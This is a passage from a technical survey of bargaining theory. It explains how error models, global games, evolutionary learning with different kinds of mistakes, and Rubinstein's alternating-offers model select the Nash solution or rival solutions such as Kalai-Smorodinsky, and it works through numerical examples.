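Mistakes are a more concrete source of this uncertainty. In Carlsson's (1991) *A bargaining model where parties make errors*, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and a small random error is added to each price. They trade if the buyer's resulting price is at least as high as the seller's. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, gives the example of online markets, where traders do not know the rounding rules or coding mistakes in the program that matches them.

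Carlsson concluded that an equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink. Van Essen found mistakes in the derivation. Carlsson assumed that errors have a maximum size, so the formula for a trader's expected payoff changes with the distance between the two prices. Carlsson used one formula throughout and differentiated it incorrectly. The criticism does not apply to a similar model with errors of unlimited size, which Ken Binmore had sketched in 1987.

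Van Essen then proved the result for a simpler case, in which both traders are risk-neutral, all errors up to a maximum size are equally likely, and each trader pays or receives the price they reported. Suppose the object is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If errors can be as large as 0.1, the seller asks for about 0.437 and the buyer bids about 0.563. They leave this gap to protect against mistakes, but trade still fails about 7% of the time. If errors can be no larger than 0.01, the prices are 0.490 and 0.510, and trade fails less than 0.1% of the time. As the maximum error shrinks to zero, both prices approach 0.5.

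In this case nobody receives the difference between the two prices. In Carlsson's model the traders share it, by trading at an agreed average of their prices. The first-order conditions indicate how this affects the outcome. Suppose player 1 receives a fraction λ of any unclaimed money and player 2 receives the rest. When player 1 raises its demand by a cent, its income rises by only 1 − λ of a cent, because it would have received part of that cent anyway. Asking for more is therefore less attractive to player 1, while the risk is the same. For small errors with a smooth distribution, the conditions in the running example are approximately

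(1 − λ)/d₁ = k and λ/(2d₂) = k.

If the players share unclaimed money equally, player 1 gets two-thirds of the total, as before. If player 1 instead receives three-quarters of the unclaimed money, player 1's share of the total falls to 0.4. The larger share of unclaimed money hurts player 1 because it leads player 1 to demand less, and in the limit no money is left unclaimed.

The shape of the error distributions has no such effect. Demands fail when the two errors together are too large, so k depends on their sum. Even if player 2 makes much larger mistakes than player 1, both face the same k, as long as each knows how error-prone the other is.

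Errors do not remove every bad equilibrium. In Van Essen's model, the seller can ask so much and the buyer offer so little that no possible error leads to trade. Neither can gain by changing only their own price, so ruling out this equilibrium requires another criterion, such as payoff dominance.

### Uncertainty about the other player's demand

Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, modeled uncertainty without errors. Each player carries out its own demand exactly, but treats the other's demand as the equilibrium demand plus a small random term. A division is robust to a given pattern of uncertainty if the players' best demands approach it as the random terms shrink.

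The conditions have the same form as Nash's, except that each player has its own k, which depends on that player's beliefs. If both players are uncertain in the same way, their values of k are equal. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game* (2018), by the same three economists, reports that equal uncertainty selects the Nash solution, while unequal uncertainty selects a weighted version that gives the less uncertain player more.

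The more uncertain player can end up with almost nothing. Suppose two risk-neutral players divide one unit and have normally distributed beliefs, with standard deviations of 0.03 for player 1 and 0.01 for player 2. Player 1 then demands about 0.09 and player 2 about 0.88. If both standard deviations shrink further in the same proportion, player 1's share goes to zero. When the noise is small, the two demands leave unclaimed an amount many times larger than player 2's standard deviation, so player 2 sees almost no danger in asking for more. Because player 1's beliefs are less certain, a slightly higher demand is still risky for player 1.

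In another construction by Andersson and colleagues, the players' beliefs have the same shape, but player 1 expects player 2 to demand slightly more than in equilibrium. By adjusting this expectation, they could make any division robust, even though the adjustment vanishes in the limit. They proved that every efficient division is robust to some pattern of uncertainty and that none is robust to all patterns.

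This is a more serious problem for Nash's argument than Duman and Trockel's. Two people with the same information about the money can easily differ in how well they predict each other. Anyone defending the Nash solution would have to explain why both should have the same uncertainty about each other.

### Global games

Andersson and colleagues take the players' doubts as given. In a global game, the doubts arise because each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed the approach around 1990.

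Van Damme illustrates it with the earlier stag hunt, in which hunting stag together pays 4 and hunting hare pays x, or x + 1 if the other player hunts stag. At first the players consider every x from −1 to 4 equally likely. Each player then observes x with their own small error.

If player 1 thinks player 2 will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth x + p. Stag is better when 3p is above x. So a player who observes a value of x below 0 hunts stag whatever the other does, and a player who observes a value above 3 hunts hare.

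If player 1 observes a value just above 0, player 2's observation is almost as likely to be below 0 as above it, and below 0 player 2 certainly hunts stag. That makes p close to one half and 3p close to 1.5, so player 1 hunts stag as well. Player 2 can work this out, which extends the range in which both hunt stag, and the argument repeats. If the errors are uniform and no larger than 0.1, the upper limit of this range moves from 0 to 0.139, then to 0.256 and 0.359. It stops rising at 3 × ½ = 3/2, where a player who observes the limit is indifferent.

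The same reasoning works downwards from 3, where players are certain to hunt hare, and stops at the same point. Players therefore hunt stag below 3/2 and hare above it, as risk dominance prescribes. This is because a player at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to be on either side of it, and so chooses a best reply to even odds of stag and hare.

The cutoff does not depend on the size of the errors. The players lack common knowledge of x however small the errors are, since player 1 may be almost certain of its value but unsure what player 2 thinks player 1 thinks. In two-by-two games, the result also holds for a wide range of prior beliefs and error distributions, provided the players initially think that either action could be dominant.

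This gives risk dominance a foundation that Harsanyi and Selten's assumption of equally likely beliefs does not provide. But it requires players to carry out many rounds of reasoning. With errors of up to 0.1, ten rounds extend the stag range only to about 0.84, and smaller errors require more rounds.

The cutoff depends on the players' attitudes to risk. Pease and Whitmeyer call one action safer than another if greater risk aversion always enlarges the set of beliefs under which it is the better choice. Hunting hare is safer than hunting stag when x is between 0 and 3, because its two payoffs lie between the two payoffs from stag. If the payoffs are money, each player already has one unit, and utility is the square root of wealth, the cutoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.14.

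### Three hunters

The link with risk dominance does not hold when there are more than two players. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, compared several theories by applying them to group stag hunts. The simplest is the earlier game, in which hunting stag pays 1 if everyone joins, except that hunting hares always pays x instead of 0.3.

Under Harsanyi and Selten's method, joint stag hunting by three hunters is risk-dominant if (1 − x)² > x, that is, if x is below about 0.382.

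In the global game, each hunter observes x with an error. A hunter who observes a value at the cutoff cannot tell whether its error is the lowest, middle or highest, so there is a one in three chance that both of the others observed lower values and hunt stag. Hunting stag is therefore worth 1/3, and the hunters choose it only if x is below 1/3. If x is 0.35, risk dominance selects hunting stag, but the global game selects hunting hares.

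Two other criteria give different answers again. One, which Güth proposed in 1990, compares the products of all the players' deviation losses. The other is Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance. Each criterion selects joint stag hunting only if x is below the value shown for it in the table.

| Criterion | Two hunters | Three hunters | Ten hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
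| Risk dominance | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.176 |
| Global game | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| Resistance dominance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the differences to what each theory assumes about correlation among the opponents' choices. In the global game, a hunter at the cutoff believes that each of the other two has an even chance of hunting stag, and that the chance that both do is 1/3. If their choices were independent, the chance that both do would be 1/4, which is the figure for resistance dominance.

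The equilibrium selected in the global game also maximises a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches alone. If everyone starts by hunting hare and the hunters switch to stag one at a time, the first two each lose x and the third gains 1 − x. The potential therefore changes by 1 − 3x, so it is higher with everyone hunting stag when x is below 1/3.

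The type of error matters even when the group and the payoffs stay the same. In a variant that van Damme and Carlsson consider, each hunter independently has a small chance of finding a hare valuable enough to abandon the stag for. If this chance is 1%, the other two hunters both stay with probability 0.98, so joint stag hunting remains an equilibrium for any ordinary safe payoff up to 0.98. Joint hare hunting also remains an equilibrium. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that independent disturbances of this kind can support every equilibrium of almost any game. Selection in a global game, by contrast, requires the players' observations to be correlated. Van Damme and Carlsson think the right kind of noise depends on the situation.

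### More actions, and what follows for bargaining

A bargainer usually has many possible demands. In their stag hunt paper, van Damme and Carlsson left open whether their approach would extend to other classes of games. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner partly answered this question in 2003 for games in which the actions have an order and a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They found that small correlated errors still lead to a single outcome, but with enough actions, that outcome can depend on how the errors are distributed.

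The demand game is not in this class, even if we count a lower demand by player 2 as a higher action. Suppose player 1 raises its demand from 0.6 to 0.8. If player 2 demands 0.5, player 1 gets nothing either way. If player 2 demands 0.3, player 1 loses 0.6 by the change, and if player 2 demands 0.2, player 1 gains 0.2. So as player 2 demands less, the change first becomes less attractive and then becomes more attractive.

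Global games therefore support the Nash solution most directly when the players can choose between only two divisions. The game is then two-by-two, and the players choose the risk-dominant division, which is the one with the larger Nash product. When they can make a full range of demands, the evidence comes from the smoothed games, where the selected division depends on whether both players face the same risk and on who receives unclaimed money.

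The approach can also apply to a later stage of bargaining. In Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, two players make demands. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses whether to stick to their own or accept the other's offer at a cost. The players learn the cost of backing down only after making their demands. Using the information structure of a global game, Dutta finds that disagreement never occurs in equilibrium if both players face the same uncertain cost.

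## Selection by learning populations

The theories so far start from two players thinking about a single game. A division can also become established because many people repeat it. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, a study of Illinois farming by Young and Burke (2000), describes how a customary contract perpetuates itself by creating expectations about what is fair. Theorists use models of learning populations to find which custom lasts longest when people sometimes depart from it.

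### Young's model

The economist H. Peyton Young applied this idea to the demand game in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). His model has two large populations, one for each role. In each period, one member of each population plays the demand game once against a member of the other. Each player looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands and makes the demand that would do best on average against that sample. Players occasionally make a mistake and demand something else. They don't look ahead or need to know the other side's utility.

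A convention is a state in which all the plays that people can remember show the same efficient division. Every sample then shows that division, so without mistakes the convention lasts forever. Any efficient division that leaves something for both players can be a convention. Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, adds that a population that makes no mistakes always ends up in a convention if each player samples less than half of the remembered plays.

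If players sometimes make mistakes, the population eventually leaves every convention, but it stays longer in some than in others. A convention is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of mistakes does. Young (1993) showed in *The Evolution of Conventions* that when mistakes are very rare, one equilibrium is typically played almost all the time.

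### Counting mistakes

Suppose the players in the running example can only make demands in tenths, and each samples 100 past demands. The convention gives player 1 a share of 0.7. Then some members of population 2 mistakenly demand 0.4 instead of 0.3. If a member of population 1 finds 15 of these mistakes in its sample, it expects a demand of 0.7 to succeed 85% of the time and be worth 0.595 on average. A demand of 0.6 would always succeed, so the player demands 0.6. If enough players draw such samples, population 2 starts to see demands of 0.6 and responds by demanding 0.4, which moves the convention to a share of 0.6 for player 1.

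The table shows how many mistakes each population must find in a sample before it gives up a tenth.

| Player 1's share | Before player 1 gives way | Before player 2 gives way | Fewest needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 30 | 13 |

The convention at 0.7 takes the most mistakes to upset. It is also the tenth with the largest Nash product.

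The convention that is hardest to leave is not always the stochastically stable one, because the population may pass through several others on its way to it. Young's method is to draw trees for each convention, with a route to it from every other one, and add up the mistakes needed along the branches. The stochastically stable convention is the one with the tree that needs the fewest mistakes. Here the easiest exit from every other convention leads towards 0.7, so finding the convention that is hardest to leave gives the same answer as Young's method.

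As the grid becomes finer, the selected division approaches the Nash solution. If the step is a small amount δ, player 1 concedes when the proportion of mistakes in its sample reaches δ/x, the proportion of its utility that it would lose by conceding. For player 2 the proportion is about δ/(2(1−x)), and the two are equal at x = 2/3. This is the same balance of proportional gains and losses as in Nash's smoothed game, although no player here calculates it.

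### Information as bargaining power

A player with a larger sample must see more mistakes before giving way. If player 1 samples k₁ past demands and player 2 samples k₂, the required numbers of mistakes are equal when k₁/x = k₂/(2(1−x)). Player 1's share, x, is then 2r/(1 + 2r), where r = k₁/k₂. If player 1's sample is twice as large as player 2's, player 1 gets four-fifths. Dias and Vetschera's model of haggling has the same formula, with confidence in place of sample sizes.

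In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some players choose a best reply to the other side's best reply. This extra step of reasoning helps those players in some cases, but if everyone is equally well informed about past play, the Nash solution is still the only long-run outcome.

In Agastya's version, each player receives a fixed fraction of any money left unclaimed, and he found that a larger fraction can hurt the player who receives it. A player who would get most of the unclaimed money back loses little by lowering their demand, so a few mistakes are enough to make that player concede. If player 1 receives three-quarters of the unclaimed money and player 2 the rest, player 1's long-run share in the running example falls to 0.4, the same figure as in the model with errors in the demands.

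### Random mistakes in the unanimity game

When players in the unanimity game make random mistakes, the population approaches a different division, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, as Young (1996) showed in *Social Coordination and Social Change*.

Even a generous mistake can upset a convention. Suppose some members of population 1 mistakenly name the division that gives player 2 the whole unit. Player 2 would get 2 from meeting one of them, compared with 2√(1−x) from the convention, and the larger this gap, the fewer mistakes are needed to make player 2 switch. Player 1 likewise compares its share x with a possible payoff of 1. The convention is hardest to upset when both players get the same fraction of the most they could get, which defines the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. At that solution, x = 0.618, about 38.2% of one population must make the mistake, compared with 36.6% at the Nash solution.

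In the demand game, a player who sees a few unusually low demands can exploit them only by risking its current share. Demands that are slightly too high upset the convention much sooner, because the other side can avoid the risk of disagreement by conceding a little.

In *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003) studied two kinds of best-response learning, one random and one continuous, and found a different simple test for stochastic stability in each. With random mistakes, they also obtained the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the unanimity game and the Nash solution in the demand game.

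### Self-serving and costly mistakes

Workers who reject a customary contract usually want better terms. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, therefore assumed that people depart from a best reply only by asking for more, and that all such demands are equally likely. If the two populations are the same size, the unanimity game now selects the Nash solution.

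In one example, three contracts are possible, giving the two sides (5, 60), (12, 20) or (36, 1). With random mistakes, the tree that leads to (12, 20) with the fewest mistakes runs from (5, 60) to (36, 1) and then to (12, 20). The first step requires mistakes by 5/41 of a population and the second by 1/21, a total of 0.17. The lowest total for (5, 60) is 0.27, so (12, 20) is stable. If mistakes are self-serving, one side has to accept worse terms at every step, which takes many more mistakes. The totals rise to 1.50 for (12, 20) and 1.46 for (5, 60), so the stable contract is now, by a narrow margin, (5, 60), which has the largest Nash product.

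Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, considered the further possibility that people make mistakes less often when they would lose more utility by them. Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the utility lost. The difficulty of leaving a convention then depends on the number of mistakes needed multiplied by the utility lost in each.

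Suppose mistakes in the unanimity game are both logit and self-serving. On a fine grid, slightly more than half of a population must ask for more before the other side gives way, whatever the current division. Both sides therefore need almost the same number of mistakes, so only the size of the loss from a mistake matters. Someone who departs from a convention loses their whole gain from it, so the population with less to lose departs more often. The most durable convention is the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal utility gains.

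If logit mistakes can go in any direction, the number of mistakes needed to displace a division and the payoff lost in each mistake both depend on the division. This leads to a new solution, which Hwang and colleagues call the logit bargaining solution. In the running example, it maximises x · 2√(1−x)/(2√(1−x) + 2), so player 1 gets 0.75.

The table shows which solution each kind of mistake selects in the unanimity game, with player 1's share in the running example.

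| | Mistakes in any direction | Self-serving mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky, 0.618 | Nash, 0.667 |
| Costly mistakes rarer (logit) | Logit, 0.750 | Egalitarian, 0.828 |

Like the egalitarian solution, the logit solution depends on the units of utility. Under the logit rule, halving the numbers that represent player 2's utility leads player 2 to make serious mistakes more often.

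Oddly, the logit solution can also give a player a smaller share when that player values its share more. If two players divide one unit and each one's utility equals its share, they split it equally. If player 1's utility rises to 1.1 times its share, player 1's share falls to about 0.43. Player 1 now has more to gain from player 2's generous mistakes, which makes conventions that favour player 1 easier to upset.

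### Logit mistakes in the demand game

In the demand game, the selected equilibrium depends less on the kind of mistake. It is the Nash solution when all mistakes are equally likely, whether or not they are self-serving. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) proved in *Positive feedback in coordination games* that the same holds for logit mistakes in any direction.

The exception is logit mistakes that are also self-serving. These select a new solution with more equal utilities than Nash's. Someone who asks for slightly too much loses their whole gain, so the difficulty of moving a convention in player 1's favour is proportional to player 1's utility times the proportional loss that player 2 would accept. In the running example, the two directions balance when

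x/(2(1−x)) = 2√(1−x)/x,

which gives x ≈ 0.736. The players' utilities are then 0.736 and 1.027, compared with 0.667 and 1.155 at the Nash solution.

### The size of each population

The Nash result for self-serving mistakes in the unanimity game depends heavily on the two populations being the same size. If everyone responds to the whole other population, the smaller population has an advantage, because fewer people make up any given proportion of it.

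Suppose population 1 has 90 members, population 2 has 100, and they divide the unit in whole cents. In the demand game, player 1's share rises only from about 0.67 to 0.69. But in the unanimity game, Naidu and colleagues' formula for counting mistakes gives a stable convention of 98 cents for player 1. At almost every division, the convention moves when slightly more than half of either population asks for more, and that takes fewer people in population 1. The convention therefore keeps moving in player 1's favor until player 2 has so little left that giving up another cent is a large proportional loss.

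Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) use this effect to explain why unequal conventions can last. They show that an unequal and inefficient convention can be stochastically stable if people's departures from it are sufficiently self-serving and the poorer class is large enough compared with the elite.

### Which mistakes do people make?

Hwang and colleagues tested their assumptions about mistakes in an experiment with 100 people in Hong Kong. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played a unanimity game with five options for 200 periods. Participants could see how the other group had just played but not what it earned, so they could not simply apply a familiar idea of fairness.

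More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that were not, 83% could be read as attempts to get more. People also departed from their best reply more often when it paid less. Both patterns fit the assumptions behind the egalitarian solution, which Hwang and colleagues consider the most likely long-run outcome of the four.

Most of the sessions did not end at the predicted division. Three settled on the Nash division, one on a division that matched both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and the logit solutions, and one on the egalitarian division. These outcomes do not refute the prediction, since 200 periods are far too few to show where a population spends most of its time. In three earlier pilot sessions, participants could see both sides' payoffs and quickly settled on the egalitarian division. They may have brought that norm from outside the laboratory.

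A general weakness of the approach is that its results depend on how mistakes are modeled. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that the selected equilibrium can change if people make mistakes at different rates in different situations. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes a partial answer by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull. If people can work to avoid mistakes, and work harder when mistakes would harm them more, then under certain conditions the error rates stay similar enough for Young's results to hold.

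### Loss aversion and attitudes to risk

Sawa (2021), in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, gave the players in Young's model a common human bias, loss aversion, which means that they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Each player may have an outside option, which they give up by entering the negotiation, and they count anything below its value as a loss.

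An outside option now has two effects. A player whose share is only slightly above the option's value resists giving up even a little. But failing to agree is more painful for a player who has turned down a good option, which makes that player more willing to concede. In one of Sawa's examples, two players with the same kind of preferences divide one unit, and only player 1 has an option. Player 1 gets half if the option is worth nothing, less than half if it is worth anything up to 0.295, and about 0.6 if it is worth 0.5. If people weigh gains and losses as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated, almost any option worth less than half the unit lowers player 1's share below half. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, a small option makes no difference.

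Attitudes to risk can also change which equilibrium a population learns to play. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies populations whose members like or dislike uncertainty about whom they will meet. When the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the one with the better worst case, sufficiently risk-seeking populations reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse ones reach the other.

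In the earlier stag hunt, for example, a large risk-neutral population settles on hare. Hunting stag pays either 4 or 0, and a risk-neutral player values a coin toss between those payoffs at their average, 2. Under the formula for equally likely mistakes, the population settles on stag if its members like risk enough to value that coin toss at more than about 2.54. This does not directly determine how players divide a gain, because no efficient division payoff-dominates another.

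### How long is the long run?

A stochastically stable convention may take an extremely long time to appear. Suppose the population in the earlier table starts with a share of 0.6 for player 1, and 1% of player 1s mistakenly demand 0.7. The chance that a sample of 100 contains the 14 mistakes needed to make one player 2 lower their demand is about 1 in 500 billion, and several players would have to draw such samples before the convention moved. In practice, a population that started at 0.6 would stay there, even though the convention at 0.7 is more durable, with a corresponding chance of about 1 in 9 trillion.

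Smaller samples shorten the wait but make the selection less precise. With samples of ten, upsetting any of the conventions at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 takes two mistakes, so the number of mistakes does not distinguish among them.

A population may change conventions faster if one event influences many people at once. Young argues that a speech or a news story can speed up change in this way without affecting which convention is most stable, as long as each event reaches only a small part of the population. Change is slower in larger populations when people respond to everyone's behaviour, because more of them must make mistakes at about the same time.

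### Two players who meet once

These results describe how often a population uses each division. They give different advice to two individuals depending on what those individuals know.

If both players belong to a population with an established custom, they should follow it, even if another division is stochastically stable. For example, if player 1 knows that everyone divides the money 60–40, player 1 should demand 0.6. If the players know that the population has existed for a very long time but not which custom it follows, the stochastically stable division is a reasonable guess.

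Players in Young's model form their expectations by sampling past demands, which two strangers with no shared history cannot do. The strangers could imagine a population and work out where it would settle, but they would have to imagine the same one. If player 1 imagines a unanimity game with self-serving logit mistakes and player 2 imagines the same game with random mistakes, player 1 will name a share of 0.828 for itself, player 2 will name 0.618 for player 1, and they will fail to agree. Harsanyi and Selten excluded history from their theory so that they could advise any two rational players.

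## How far the methods agree on the Nash solution

Under their standard assumptions, Zeuthen's concession rule, risk dominance, Nash's smoothed demand game and Young's learning populations all lead to the Nash solution. So does the best-known model of haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Rubinstein replaced the demand game with a game in which only one equilibrium is credible, instead of choosing among the demand game's equilibria.

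### Alternating offers

Player 1 proposes a division of one unit. Player 2 either accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round, and the players keep taking turns, with no deadline, until one accepts. Suppose for now that each player's utility equals its share, and that a share received one round later is worth δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1.

Every division is still a Nash equilibrium outcome of this game. If player 1 is determined to hold out for 0.9, player 2 does best to settle for 0.1. But this threat is not credible, because with δ = 0.9 player 1 would accept an immediate offer of 0.85. Getting 0.9 a round later is worth only 0.81 now. Rubinstein therefore looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point of the game onwards, including points the players do not expect to reach.

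Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, and keeping x then is worth δx now. The proposer offers just enough to make accepting as good as refusing, so

1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

The players agree at once. The proposer gets 0.526 if δ is 0.9 and 0.503 if δ is 0.99.

This derivation assumes that every proposer keeps the same share. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that does not need this assumption. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A player who refuses can expect at most δM, so a proposer can always secure 1 − δM, and therefore m ≥ 1 − δM. A player who refuses can also expect at least δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

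### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons to settle, impatience and the fear that the talks will collapse. In the model of the second, the players don't mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a probability p that no further offer is possible.

The running example fits this version, because player 2's utility of 2√(1−x) describes an attitude to risk. Suppose player 1 always proposes a share x for itself, player 2 always proposes a share y for player 1, and a breakdown leaves both with nothing. Each proposal makes the other player indifferent between accepting and refusing:

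y = (1 − p)x and √(1−x) = (1 − p)√(1−y).

If p is 10%, player 1 proposes 0.701 and player 2 proposes 0.631. If p is 1%, they propose 0.670 and 0.663. As p falls, both proposals approach two-thirds, the Nash share.

This follows from the two conditions. Moving from player 1's proposal to player 2's multiplies player 1's utility by 1 − p and divides player 2's by the same number, so both proposals have the same Nash product. As p shrinks, the proposals move together, and the peak of the Nash product always lies between them. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, van Damme connects this to Nash's remark that the independence of irrelevant alternatives amounts to saying that a proposed deal competes only with small modifications of itself.

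Both versions approach a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the utilities and disagreement points differ. If the parties settle because they are impatient, the utilities describe their attitudes to delay, and the disagreement point is what they get while they continue to disagree. If they settle because negotiations might break down, the disagreement point is what they get after a breakdown.

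The difference can be large. Suppose two risk-neutral, equally patient players divide a dollar, and player 1 could get 0.36 elsewhere. If only impatience matters and player 1 is free to leave after refusing an offer, the option makes no difference in the limit, because player 1 gets 0.5 by staying. If player 1 goes to the alternative only when bargaining breaks down, and only the risk of breakdown matters, player 1 gets 0.68 under the Nash solution. If impatience and the risk of breakdown are equally strong, the formula in the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues puts the disagreement point halfway, at 0.18, and player 1 gets 0.59. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave 0.6 for the same option. Binmore and colleagues call their disagreement with Harsanyi and Selten on outside options worrying, though the models are not strictly comparable.

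The Nash solution gives a complete prediction only after someone has decided what disagreement means. For a strike, the survey recommends using what the two sides receive while the strike lasts, whereas economists who model wages commonly use the other jobs the workers could take and the other workers the firm could hire.

### When money comes in cents

Rubinstein's result also requires perfectly divisible money, as van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) showed in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*. If two risk-neutral players divide $50,000 in whole cents, the interest rate is 10% a year, and a round takes one minute, then every division is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

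In one equilibrium, both players always propose that player 1 get $45,000 of the $50,000, and each refuses anything less than their own share. If money were perfectly divisible, player 1 could profitably ask for slightly more. Refusing would cost player 2 a minute's interest on $5,000, about a tenth of a cent, so player 2 would accept any smaller loss to settle now. But the least extra that player 1 can ask for is one cent, and player 2 does better to refuse that. The same reasoning applies to any other division, because a minute's interest even on the full $50,000 is just under a cent. Other equilibria involve many rounds of delay before the players agree.

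With rounds of a day instead of a minute, a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs differ by at most about $36.50. If the length of a round stays fixed while the money unit shrinks towards zero, only Rubinstein's division remains. When both the round length and the money unit are tiny, the prediction therefore depends on which is smaller. Van Damme and colleagues conclude that a model should include both or neither. Binmore and colleagues reply, in effect, that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than they do short delays.

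Neither position seems compelling for real bargainers, who would hardly notice a tenth of a cent. The problem is much less serious when a refusal carries an appreciable risk of breakdown. A 1% risk costs a player who expects $25,000 about $250, so a cent is no longer enough to sustain an arbitrary division.

### The condition the methods share

A player's risk limit for demanding one more cent is roughly the utility of that cent divided by the player's total gain from the agreement. At an even split in the running example, player 1 would accept a risk of up to about 2% for another cent, and player 2 only about 1%. Player 1 can therefore press harder, and its share rises until it reaches two-thirds, where both players would accept a risk of about 1.5%.

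The Nash solution is the division at which these ratios are equal:

u₁′(x)/u₁(x) = u₂′(1 − x)/u₂(1 − x).

Here each u is a player's utility gain over the disagreement point, as a function of that player's own share, and u′ is the rate at which this gain rises with the share. When both utilities are smooth and concave, the division that meets this condition also maximizes the Nash product.

Each method reaches this condition through a different danger.

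| Method | Danger in pressing further | How the ratios matter |
|---|---|---|
| Zeuthen's rule | Both parties may hold | The party with the lower ratio concedes |
| Risk dominance | The other player may follow the rival equilibrium | Of two nearby divisions, the one better for the party with the higher ratio dominates |
| Smoothed demand game | The demands may prove incompatible | Both parties face the same added risk, so their ratios must match |
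| Learning in the demand game | Some opponents may not give way | The population with the lower ratio concedes after fewer mistakes |
| Alternating offers | A refusal may end the talks | Each proposal leaves the other party willing to run the same risk |

Rasmusen's model of toughness works similarly, since the player with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

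Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, define the solution using only preferences over gambles, without a product of utilities. An agreement qualifies if, whenever one party would risk a breakdown to get something else, the other would run the same risk to keep the agreement. If player 1's share is two-thirds, player 1 would accept a risk of up to 16.7% to get 0.8 instead. Player 2 would accept up to 22.5% to avoid that change, so player 1's objection fails.

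### Is the agreement independent evidence?

In the early 1950s, Nash proposed testing solutions like his own by modelling the negotiation as a game and finding its equilibria. This approach is now called the Nash program. Binmore and colleagues describe its ultimate aim as classifying the institutions in which people bargain and finding a suitable solution for each. Van Damme sees a practical advantage in turning disputes about which outcomes are reasonable into disputes about whether the rules of the game are appropriate.

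The methods that lead to the Nash solution have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. None of them compares one party's utility with the other's, because each uses only ratios within a party's own utility. In their standard versions, they all treat the parties alike, with equal patience, equal uncertainty or equal samples of past play. The outcome depends on the alternatives close to the agreement, not on the most each party could conceivably gain. These features correspond closely to scale invariance, symmetry and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Together with efficiency, those axioms leave only the Nash solution, so the methods should be expected to agree.

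Harsanyi and Selten wanted risk dominance to reproduce Nash's result, so its agreement with the Nash solution adds little evidence. Zeuthen wrote twenty years before Nash, Rubinstein's assumptions concern only preferences over time, and Young's players just respond to past demands. These results are better evidence that the Nash solution suits a wide range of bargaining procedures, but weaker evidence about what two players should do when they must name their demands simultaneously, because Rubinstein's players alternate offers, which is a different game.

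An assumption about beliefs can also largely determine the result. Dan Anbar and Ehud Kalai showed in 1978 that players reach the Nash solution if each considers all of the other's possible demands equally likely. In the running example, suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to demand any utility from 0 to 2. A demand for a share x of the money then succeeds with probability √(1−x), so its expected utility is x√(1−x), which is half the Nash product. Player 1 therefore demands two-thirds. If player 1 instead considers all shares of the money equally likely, it maximises x(1−x) and demands half. Player 2 still demands a third, leaving a sixth of the money unclaimed.

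Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, tried to justify the beliefs instead of assuming them. He required that they lead to an efficient agreement, that no other efficient agreement be more probable under them, and that they stay the same when the set of possible agreements changes very slightly. Only the Nash solution meets all three conditions. But the first condition assumes that the players' demands will be compatible, which is much of what a theory of selection has to explain.

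### Procedures that lead elsewhere

Some procedures give weight to each party's best possible outcome, and these can lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In a mechanism Hervé Moulin designed in 1984, the players bid probabilities for the right to propose first. If the other player refuses the winner's proposal, that player can make a counterproposal, which takes effect with the probability the winner bid; otherwise both get nothing.

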